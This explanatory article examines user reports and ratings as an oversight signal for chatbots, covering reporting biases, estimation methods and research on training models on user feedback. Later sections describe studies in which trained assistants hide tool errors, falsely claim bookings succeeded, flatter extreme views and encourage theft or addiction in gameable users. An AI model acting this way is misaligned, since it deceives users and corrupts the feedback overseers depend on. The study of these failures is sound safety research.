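# User-Reported Discomfort as an Oversight Signal for Conversational AI

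## What users can report and how companies use it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude hold open-ended conversations with the public, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI present similar technology as a friend, partner or fictional character. The companies cannot have staff read everything their models write. Users are an inexpensive source of information about the models' bad behaviour. They may press a thumbs-down button, file a report, protest in the chat or leave. Each of these is a discomfort signal, which is something a user does in or around a chatbot that may show unease.

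Companies use these signals for supervision and auditing. In supervision, they train the model on the signals. In auditing, they use the signals to find, count or track bad behaviour without training on them. How well either works depends first on what a company receives when a user objects, which is often not much.

### From the user to the company

An explicit report is feedback that a user gives deliberately. In ChatGPT, it usually starts with the thumbs-down under a reply. According to OpenAI, a user reports a conversation by pressing the thumbs-down, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Users press the same button for a bad recipe and for a message that frightened them, so only the reason code, the label they choose from the menu, distinguishes the two. The "Safety or Legal concern" label covers both replies that upset the user and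 replies the user thinks are unlawful.

When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The full conversation gives reviewers context, but someone who has just had an intimate or shameful exchange has a reason not to send it in.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes how the company handles feedback on Claude's commercial products. When a user rates a response, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. An analyst who follows these rules cannot tell from the feedback whether the same person had twenty similar conversations without rating any of them, or stopped using Claude the next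 day. Organisations can also switch off the thumbs buttons for their members, in which case the lack of ratings from that workplace does not show whether anyone there felt discomfort.

Report forms take more work and focus more on legality. In its web form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for links to the content, further details and, if the user thinks the content is illegal, the specific law. It doesn't ask how the content affected the person reporting it. This is partly for regulatory reasons, since OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* ties its illegal-content form to Article 16 of that act, the European Union's law on online services. Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, has similar requirements. Its *How can I report harmful or illegal content* requires users to choose a category and supply the full link before describing the problem. OpenAI's *How do I report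 harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* notes that people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. Forms like these suit a bystander who has come across someone else's chat much better than a distressed participant.

The remedies are also better suited to offending content written by people than by models. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists account restrictions, warnings, limits on sharing and the removal of forum posts. None of these does much about a message that ChatGPT itself wrote. OpenAI also says a Model Quality team may apply filters after a report, but the stated aim is to keep ChatGPT away from unreliable sources.

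In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, drew harmful replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from ChatGPT, and reported the 20 worst individually. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks and didn't indicate which report it was answering. The test used a single account and measured only replies to the complainant, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the other 19 reports internally. But a user who gets no reply has little reason to file a second report.

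Replika comes closer to asking about feelings. Users can press on a message to vote it up or down, or press longer to label it "Love", "Offensive", "Funny" or "Meaningless". Replika says the downvote is for messages where "something felt off", which is close to a report of discomfort. Users can also report hostile messages through a "Report a problem" option and add a short comment.

Replika also occasionally asks users, "How does this conversation make you feel?" They can answer better, the same or worse, or swipe the question away. This reaches some people who would never complain on their own, but it doesn't show which message made them feel worse. The wording of the answers also matters. "Worse" at least measures a change, whereas an older Replika post listed the options as happy, neutral and sad, and a person can end a conversation about a dead parent sad but still be glad they had it.

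People also complain in the chat itself. A message such as "Stop, that's creepy" reaches the model at once, but it reaches the company only if the company can pick it out of the logs. Angry wording like this is an implicit signal, behaviour from which a company has to infer unease. Rephrasing the same request four times is another. Companies can look for angry wording with sentiment analysis, software that sorts text into positive, negative or neutral. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion services whether they had used it between July and September 2025, and all four said they had not (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 2026).

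Their reasons differ. Chai argued that the technique is wrong for fiction, and classifies the user's intent instead. This is a fair objection, since an angry line in a role-play may belong to the story. Nomi told eSafety that a well-trained language model detects distress by itself. That may be true, but a kind response to an upset user does not give the company a record that anything went wrong. Character.AI was working on a sentiment tool. Even a perfect tool could analyze only what people write, and only 4% of the Australian children who had felt something negative because of a chatbot told the chatbot every time.

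Abandonment, which means ending a conversation or dropping the product without saying why, gives the company the least information. The company has the last message and a timestamp, but it can't tell whether the user got the answer or closed the app in disgust unless something earlier in the conversation indicates which.

### Training on the signals

Supervision usually works through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, scores each of the several responses the model writes, and then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward, in practice combines several sources, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights determine which source has the most influence when they conflict.

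Users rate only a small share of a chatbot's responses, but training also requires scores for responses no user has seen. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how users would rate a new response. It then uses these predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. Biases in who clicks thumbs up or down, and why, carry over into the predictions and then into the chatbot.

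Replika uses users' votes to train its language model, and concedes that the model may start to agree too much when people upvote agreement. OpenAI found a similar tendency in an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training, and soon withdrew the update. Feedback is gameable when a model can earn approval in ways that do not serve the user, such as flattery.

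Companies can also train on conversations that nobody rated. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tune their models (train them further) on users' past conversations. All three described filters for forbidden subjects such as child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Unless the companies also screen for discomfort, a conversation that made the user miserable for some other reason can pass these filters and enter the training data.

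Mistaken reports do more damage when a company uses them to train a model than when it uses them to audit one. An auditor can read the conversation and dismiss the report, but a mistaken rating used in training slightly shifts the model's behaviour, and this effect is repeated wherever the reward model detects something similar. Using reports for both purposes, as Replika does with its votes and "Offensive" flags, creates another problem. Once a company has trained a model to attract fewer flags, a fall in flags is weaker evidence that the model has improved.

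### Four jobs for an audit

Auditing covers several jobs, and a signal can be good at one and hopeless at another.

Discovery, finding a kind of problem that nobody had thought to look for, is the least demanding use of user reports. One clear report can be enough, even if a thousand other users report nothing. Free text helps most here, because a menu lists only the problems its designers already knew about.

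Companies can use flags as an alarm by watching for sudden changes in their number. If "Offensive" flags double overnight after an update, the company should investigate, even if it doesn't know what share of offensive messages users flag. The increase suggests a problem with the update only if users' flagging habits haven't changed, since a redesigned button or a news story can also double the flags.

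Estimating prevalence, the share of all conversations in which a given problem occurs, requires far more. eSafety published how many reports worldwide each companion service had confirmed as breaches of its own terms in those three months. Character.AI had 3,164 about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Chai had 504, 8 and 28 in the same categories. Nomi had none about pornography and two in each of the other categories.

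These figures don show that Nomi was the safest of the three, because they don't include the number of conversations and count only breaches of each company's own rules. The fourth service, Chub AI, did not mention pornography in its terms and so had no figure for it. All 47 of its reports about child sexual exploitation came from trusted flaggers (people or bodies with recognised expertise in harmful content) rather than ordinary users.

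Finally, companies use A/B tests to decide whether to release a new version of a product. They randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results. Before a launch, OpenAI runs such a test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Replika compares flags, and reports that its better models tend to draw fewer "Offensive" ones. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of habitual complainers in each group, which keeps them from skewing the comparison. But if the new version is more pleasant to use and worse for people, it will still draw fewer flags and wrongly appear better.

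Precision and recall measure how good a set of reports is. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of actual problems that users reported. Suppose a companion app's chatbot makes an unwanted sexual advance in 1,000 conversations in a week. Users report 200 conversations for this, and 50 of the reports are correct. Precision is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Recall is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

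Staff can calculate precision by reading the 200 reports. To calculate recall, they also need to know about the 950 cases that nobody reported, which means searching conversations without relying on reports. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about one case. Of the four companion services, only Character.AI told eSafety that it measures precision and recall, and it was describing its monitoring tools. The regulator's counts of confirmed reports don't provide either measure, because they leave out the reports that companies rejected and the problems that users didn't report.

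### Discomfort and harm

Both measures also depend on what the company counts as a problem. A report is direct evidence that a user is upset, but it is evidence of harm only to the extent that harm and discomfort occur together. Users can be harmed without feeling discomfort, or feel discomfort without being harmed.

| | The user feels discomfort | The user feels none |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | A companion chatbot makes an unwanted sexual advance | A chatbot confirms a user's delusion that the neighbours are poisoning the water |
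| **No harm** | A chatbot correctly tells a user that a business plan will lose money | A chatbot helps a user to plan a week of dinners |

Report buttons work best for unwanted advances. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) catalogues 52 chatbot incidents, including complaints from Replika users about unwanted sexual messages. Even in these cases, some users will feel the harm and not report it. This is unreported harm, which includes all harm without an explicit report, whether or not the user felt it.

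An auditor who follows up on the business plan report loses a few minutes and finds nothing wrong. Using the report to train the model does more harm, because a model that loses reward whenever it disappoints someone has an incentive to soften the truth.

A better button would not help in the case of the delusion, because the user is content. The catalogue includes a similar case, in which a Replika chatbot affirmed Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail went over the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Sometimes the discomfort comes too late, as it did for the lawyer who believed ChatGPT's invented court cases were real and submitted them to a judge. Sometimes the person harmed is not the user. When ChatGPT wrongly said that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had served time for bribery, the user who asked had no reason to feel uneasy.

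Stanley and Lettie then matched 30 safeguards to ten kinds of risk, using published evidence where they found it and their own judgement elsewhere. They listed user feedback and reporting as a safeguard against false information, bad advice, leaks of private data, abusive content, bias and chatbots that take on unsuitable roles. They did not list it as a safeguard against emotional bonds between users and chatbots, the category where they placed the Chail case.

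## What a report rate can and cannot show

A company can count its reports exactly, but it wants to know how many conversations did harm. The report propensity, the probability that a user who meets a problem reports it, links the two numbers. Some people complain readily and others almost never do. When the people who report differ from those who don't, the reports don't accurately reflect everyone else's experience, an error statisticians call selection bias.

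### The reporting equation

Divide the users into groups. For each group, let n be the number of conversations, h the share that are harmful, p the report propensity, and f the share of harmless conversations that users report anyway. Adding up over the groups (Σ) gives

expected reports = Σ (n × h × p) + Σ (n × (1 − h) × f)

The left-hand sum counts reports of real harm, and the right-hand sum counts mistaken ones.

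Suppose that a chatbot has a million conversations a month and, for now, that none of its user reports are mistaken. Group A is most of the public. Group B is small and experiences harm far more often but rarely reports it, perhaps because its members talk to the chatbot about things they wouldn't want a stranger to read. Partway through the year, an update halves A's harm rate and doubles B's.

| | Conversations | Harm rate | Harms | Report propensity | Reports |
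|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 10% | 450 |
| B, before | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| A, after | 900,000 | 0.25% | 2,250 | 10% | 225 |
| B, after | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

Before the update, B bears 53% of the harm but files 10% of the reports. That share of reports looks normal because B also has 10% of the conversations. After the update, reports fall from 500 to 325, while harms rise from 9,500 to 12,250.

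The total fell in this example because harm moved from people who complain to people who don't, not because anyone became less willing to report. An A/B test would not catch this, because the new version would draw 35% fewer reports from the same mix of users.

Mistaken reports make the total even harder to interpret. If users report one harmless conversation in a thousand, the company receives about 990 mistaken reports on top of the 500 genuine ones, and the fall in reports after the update shrinks from 35% to 12%. A change in the total can come from any term in the equation, including n, the amount of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends estimating trends in harm and exposure separately, and distinguishing both from changes in reporting.

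Breaking the reports down by group can help. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the users. It proves that if the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, then its harm rate is at least β/b times the average. After the invented update, B files 31% of the reports with 10% of the conversations, so β is about 3.1. If the company is confident that B doesn't over-report, it can set b to 1 and conclude that B's harm rate is at least 3.1 times the average (the true figure is 8.2).

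So breaking the reports down by group would have raised an alarm that the total did not. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, where sorting the reports of heart inflammation by demographic group could have confirmed sooner who was at risk. But the test flags only groups that are over-represented among the reports. Before the update, B already had five times the average harm rate, and the test would not have flagged it. The company also has to be able to identify the group's members. It may know a user's country and subscription, but it probably doesn't record whether they are lonely.

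### Missing not at random

In a simple model, every conversation has a label, harmful or harmless, and the company learns the label for only some conversations. If a coin toss decides which labels it learns, the rest are missing completely at random, and the known ones are a fair sample. If the chance of learning a label depends only on things the company has recorded, such as the user's country, the company can adjust for them. Labels are missing not at random when that chance depends on the label itself, even among users whose records are the same.

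Whether a user reports a harm depends partly on the harm itself. People press the report button because something is wrong, but the shame or attachment that comes with certain harms can keep them from pressing it. Recommender systems, the software that picks films or posts for users, have a milder version of this problem. Users tend to rate what they like, so bad ratings are more likely to be missing, as *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) notes.

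Collecting more reports does not fix this. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys with official figures on how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccination. A survey that recruited people through Facebook collected about 250,000 answers a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been, and by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

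They explain the result with a formula for the error:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of answers, and σ the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between what a person's answer would be and whether the survey records it. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero.

In the invented chatbot before the update, the true harm rate is 0.95%, so σ is about 0.097. Suppose users rate 10,000 of the million conversations, and the company uses the harm rate among those 10,000 as its estimate for all of them. The square root is then about 9.95. A correlation of 0.01 adds about one percentage point, so the estimate is 1.9%, about twice the true rate. If the service and the number of ratings both grow tenfold, the same correlation produces the same error, but the margin of error around the wrong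 estimate shrinks by about two thirds.

Biased data can still show a trend accurately if the bias is constant, because it cancels out when an analyst subtracts one month from the next. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 answers a week, typically estimated the overall vaccination rate no better than a random sample of two people would. Surveys of this kind did better at estimating changes over time and, in the American data, differences between women and men. But the bias in the American surveys grew from January to May, and in the chatbot example it changes even though both propensities stay fixed.

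### Inverse propensity weighting

If the company knew each group's propensity, it could work backwards. A group that reports one harm in ten has ten harms behind every report, so each report should count ten times. This is inverse propensity weighting, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applies to the ratings in recommender systems:

estimated harms = Σ (reports ÷ p)

After the update this gives 225/0.10 + 100/0.01 = 12,250, which is exactly right.

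The estimate is right only if p is right. If the company believes that B's propensity is 2%, it estimates 2,250 + 5,000 = 7,250 after the update. The same mistake gives 7,000 before the update, so a 29% rise in harm looks like a rise of less than 4%.

Low propensities also make the estimate noisy. Each report from B stands for 100 harms, and chance alone would typically move B's monthly count by about ten, which shifts the estimate by 1,000. Analysts sometimes reduce this noise by capping the weights, a method known as clipping. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions clipping but still calls setting the propensities a major challenge. In the example, capping the weights at 50 would have the same effect as the mistaken 2%. Staff should also check the reports before weighting them, because one mistaken report from B would add 100 harms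 that never happened to the estimate.

Surveys of who complains can suggest a rough value for p. To measure it properly, the company needs a set of harms that it found without relying on reports, and with a good enough set it would hardly need the reports. Weighting by group is also crude. *StableDR* (2022) defines the propensity as the chance of a rating given a user's and item's recorded features, so two users who look identical in the records get the same weight even if one is too ashamed to report. If some users never report at all, weighting can't correct for their absence because they have no reports to weight.

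### Asking users at random

Instead of waiting for complaints, a company can pick conversations at random and ask the user whether anything went wrong. Replika's occasional question about how a conversation makes the user feel is a relative of this. The estimate is

estimated harms = N × (answers reporting harm ÷ all answers)

Suppose the company asks users about 10,000 of the million conversations before the update. If everyone answers correctly, about 95 people report harm. The estimate for all million conversations is then 9,500, give or take 1,900.

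In practice, many people dismiss the question without answering. If half of the users asked in group A answer but only a tenth of those in group B do, the estimate drops to about 6,000 harms before the update and about 4,600 after it. Even though the company asked a random sample of users, its estimate falls after the update when the actual number of harms rose.

Weighting the answers by group corrects the estimate if, within each group, people who were harmed are as likely to answer as everyone else. This is a strong assumption. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 were off by more than their margins of error. The median error was 9.8 percentage points.

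The timing of the question can also bias the sample. If it appears after the tenth message, a user who closed the app in disgust after the third never sees it. The company has to choose the sample of conversations first and then follow up on all of them, including those the user abandoned. Even then, it will miss people who don't know that anything went wrong.

### Capture-recapture

A company can estimate the total number of harmful conversations from the overlap between two lists, one from users and one from reviewers who don't know what users reported. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

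Suppose users report 400 cases, reviewers find 300, and 60 appear on both lists. Users caught 60 of the reviewers' 300, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all the cases, then

estimated cases = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

Together, the two lists contain 640 different cases, so the other 1,360 are on neither. This method is closely related to propensity weighting. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes the task as estimating the probability of capture and using it to scale up the observed count. The overlap between the lists lets the company estimate that probability instead of guessing it.

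*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives the standard assumptions that the population doesn't change during the count, that analysts can match records between the lists, and that every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. The last is the least plausible here. If users and reviewers both notice mainly blatant abuse, the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. An overlap of 120 would halve the estimate to 1,000. If users report insults while reviewers search for dangerous medical advice, the overlap might be 30 and the estimate 4,000. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that wrongly assuming equal chances can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways.

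There could also be 3,000 more harms that users never report and the reviewers' search misses. For instance, a chatbot's agreement with a deluded user may read like friendly conversation to someone searching for abuse. The counts would still be 400, 300 and 60, and the estimate would still be 2,000, but the true total would be 5,000, and no one could detect the error from the lists alone.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such estimate depends on an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that the data can't test this assumption. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. The paper advises producing no estimate if no assumption can be justified. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) suggests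 the more modest target of counting only the cases whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. A chatbot company that did this would have to admit that its total leaves out the people who rarely report and whom its reviewers rarely find.

A better review can bring many of the silent cases into the estimate. According to *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), the simple formula holds if one of the lists comes from a random sample of the whole population. In the example, the reviewers found 15% of the original 2,000 cases. If they read a random 15% of all conversations and can recognise the harm, they also find 450 of the 3,000 silent cases. Their list grows to 750, the overlap stays at 60, and the estimate becomes 400 × 750 ÷ 60 = 5,000, which is the true total. The estimate still leaves out silent cases that the reviewers cannot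 recognise.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, developed this design for disease testing, where people who feel ill are more likely to volunteer. They draw the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected can't influence who volunteers. They also correct for imperfect tests, and the formula they use for the random sample carries over to imperfect reviewers:

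corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that reviewers flag, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that they don't flag. If 0.95% of conversations are harmful, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99%, then reviewers flag about 1.75% of conversations, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.95%.

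When harms are rare, the company needs an almost exact estimate of its reviewers' specificity. If their true specificity is 99.5% and the company believes it is 99%, the corrected rate will be 0.32%, about a third of the true rate. Rare harms also take a lot of reading to find. At a harm rate of 0.95%, even reviewers with perfect judgement would have to read about 32,000 conversations to find 300 cases.

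### Worst-case bounds

A company that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate the range its data allow. If staff have confirmed all 325 reports made after the update, there were at least 325 harms. Without further assumptions, every unreported conversation could also have been harmful, so the upper bound is 1,000,000. The true number must lie within this range, but the range is too wide to be useful for planning.

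Mild assumptions narrow it. If p lies between a low and a high value for each group, then

Σ (reports ÷ highest p) ≤ harms ≤ Σ (reports ÷ lowest p)

Suppose the company puts A's propensity between 5% and 20% and B's between 0.5% and 2%. The number of harms would then be between 4,750 and 19,000 before the update and between 6,125 and 24,500 after it. These ranges overlap too much to show whether things got better or worse.

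If each group's propensity to report stayed the same, whether harm rose or fell depends on the ratio between the two propensities, so the company doesn't need to know each one separately. A's reports fell by 225 and B's rose by 50. Harm therefore increased if 50/p for group B is larger than 225/p for group A, which happens when A's users are more than 4.5 times as likely to report as B's. The company's own assumptions allow the ratio to be anything from 2.5 to 40, so it would need better evidence before calling the update an improvement. If it tightened those assumptions just to get a decisive answer, the range might no longer contain the true ratio.

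### Twitter's "See less often" button

The methods above treat reports as an incomplete list of harms. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) instead uses a negative signal to interpret users' other behaviour. A user may reply out of delight or anger, or click out of curiosity. But Twitter users could also press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the paper assumes that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet. It calls a behaviour with a known meaning an anchor.

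If only people who don't value a tweet ever press the button, then for users who behaved in some way b, such as opening the tweet,

share who did not value it = (share who pressed the button) ÷ (share who pressed it among those who did not value it)

As a hypothetical example, say users press the button only on tweets they don't value. If they press it on 2% of all the tweets they open, and on 5% of the opened tweets they don't value, then they don't value 40% of the tweets they open.

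The denominator is again a propensity, so the anchor does not remove the problem. To estimate it, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this a heuristic that needs care, because an algorithm built to win clicks may increase clicks without increasing value. The method also assumes that value affects whether users press the button regardless of what else they have done, that pressing it doesn't cause the other behaviours, and that a press means the same thing whether or not the user opened the tweet first.

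The researchers fitted the model to three days of notification data from millions of users. The estimated probability that a user valued the tweet rose from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.65 after a click on the notification, 0.84 after a click on a link in the tweet, and 0.93 after a reply. A previous version had estimated only 0.32 after a click on the notification, which would make a click evidence that the user did not value the tweet. The researchers traced this to users who opened a tweet to see what it was before pressing "See less often", and they added this dependence to the model. Chatbot data could easily mislead in the same way, since a person usually has to read a disturbing conversation before reporting it.

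Their evidence for the final model is that its results fall in a sensible order. They recommend checking the results against what users said they valued, but did not do this themselves. The 0.93 is therefore an inference that depends on the assumptions, not a measured satisfaction rate.

A thumbs-down would be a less reliable anchor for a chatbot. Users may press it on a valuable reply, such as one telling them that their business plan will lose money. A user whose delusion the chatbot confirms may never press it, and the model could count that user's long, frequent visits as signs of value.

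Later papers have varied this method. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses Facebook's "love" reaction as a positive anchor and judges other reactions by how closely they correlate with it, though it notes that a platform could survey users directly. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), on short videos, uses a model that accounts for differences in how readily users respond. One part of the model predicts feedback from the length of the video, the session and the user's general tendency to respond, which encourages the part that represents value to explain the rest. This should stop habitual likers from dominating the results. But it could backfire with a group like B, whose members complain little and suffer a lot, because the model may treat some of their suffering as a fixed habit.

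### When users see only part of what the AI did

Even if every user rated every conversation, the ratings could mislead, because people rate only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a company trains an AI on such ratings and treats them as if the users had seen everything.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user's log. Suppose, with invented values, that the user would give −2 to a failed installation with a visible error, 0 to a skipped installation, and −5 to a concealed failure. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the user thinks concealment is only 10% likely, their expected rating for an empty log is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. That is higher than the −2 for a visible error, so training on the user's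 ratings rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. The incentive would disappear only if the user thought concealment was at least 40% likely.

In general, training steers the AI towards behaviour that appears valuable when averaged over everything the user thinks might have happened. Lang and colleagues call the gap between −0.5 and −5 overestimation error. An AI that increases this error on average, and looks better as a result, shows deceptive inflation. In overjustification, a less obvious failure, the AI does worse work to stop the user from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded.

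They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on appearances does not produce the truly best behaviour and that behaviour does not look best to the user. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees. It also assumes that the user prefers options with higher expected value, with some random error. They regard this second assumption as generous to the method, since real people are less consistent.

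Lang and colleagues examine whether a company could correct for what users can't see. They suppose that it has unlimited ratings and knows exactly what users believe on seeing any given log. Sometimes that is enough to recover what users value. In other cases, several different sets of values would produce exactly the same ratings, which they call ambiguity. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show how much users would mind errors being hidden. This is a stricter limit than missing reports because it remains even when every user reports.

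The researchers also tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had produced bad behaviour. Taking the user's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three, although in one of those the theory still predicted ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the assistant continued to hide errors.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling users' beliefs about a smaller number of features, because real users don't hold neat probabilities over everything an AI might have done. They cite an experiment in which people watching a video credited a simulated robot hand with grasping a ball when it was only hovering in front of it. If the company knew what the viewers believed, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering. The ambiguity disappears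 if people's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features. The paper is theoretical, and adapting large AI models to find out what people believe is still only a proposal.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) change the timing of people's ratings rather than their beliefs. They trained small language models to advise shoppers, with a larger model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One model learned to claim falsely that products had the screen resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw the outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose. But the outcomes were simulated, and a shopper discovers that a screen is wrong much sooner than a companion app's user discovers that a year of advice was bad. A company could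 still ask for a second rating a week later, though it would need a way to reach people who had stopped using the product.

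## Experiments that train models on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval could teach a chatbot to encourage addiction, theft and violence. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging all three behaviors in users who wanted to hear it. When only a few users wanted to hear it, the model learned to identify them.

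### From clicks to training

Many training methods need comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Clicks on thumbs rarely come in pairs. One user likes an answer about tax, and another dislikes an answer about a cough. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can learn from unpaired ratings like these. Williams and colleagues ran it in a loop:

1. The chatbot holds 160 conversations, each starting from a different prompt.
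2. Another model plays the user and rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers average the ratings over the conversation.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The researchers discard the other 140.
4. KTO adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write the replies in the first group and less likely to write those in the second.
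5. The adjusted chatbot starts again at step 1 with new prompts.

The researchers kept only the replies with the most extreme ratings because real users rate few replies, and the model simulating the user did not reliably leave most replies unrated.

Step 4 works by reducing a loss, a number that falls as the chatbot's habits come to match the ratings. In its basic form, the loss for one rated reply is

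loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio between the adjusted chatbot's probability of writing this reply and a fixed reference copy's probability of writing it. The term z measures how far the chatbot has drifted from that copy in general, and β, which Williams and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds. If z is 0 and a reply that users liked becomes 20 times as likely, r is about 3 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.43. If users had disliked the reply, the same change would raise the loss to 0.57, so training would make the reply less likely.

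The formula has no term for the reason behind a click, and the rating applies to every word of the reply.

KTO also can't reward a reply the chatbot never writes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved almost entirely soundly at the start, apart from some of its advice to undecided users and a habit of agreeing about politics. But some of its sound replies were slightly less critical of a bad idea than others. If those scored best, the next round started from a slightly less critical chatbot, and the same shift could happen again in each later round.

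### What the chatbot learned

The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback.

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to replace the stock so nobody would notice.

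In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. Through training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of concealment in theory.

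Users in the advice setting were undecided about whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes or neglecting their medication. The simulation determined whether they went ahead. Those who did had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot began leaving out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

Before training, the chatbot in the political setting often inferred a user's views from the question and agreed with them. After training, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

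Ratings rose during training in all four settings, so a company that counted thumbs-downs would have seen an improvement. Asking users to rate the conversation again a week later might have exposed the false bookings, but probably not the political flattery.

### When 2% of users are gameable

Because not all real people who confide in a therapy chatbot want encouragement to drink, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users, whose approval a chatbot can win by harmful means, rewarded encouragement to drink, while the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot also saw notes on each user, describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

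Even when there were only 2% of users whose ratings could be gamed, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this was the best way to earn high ratings from both groups.

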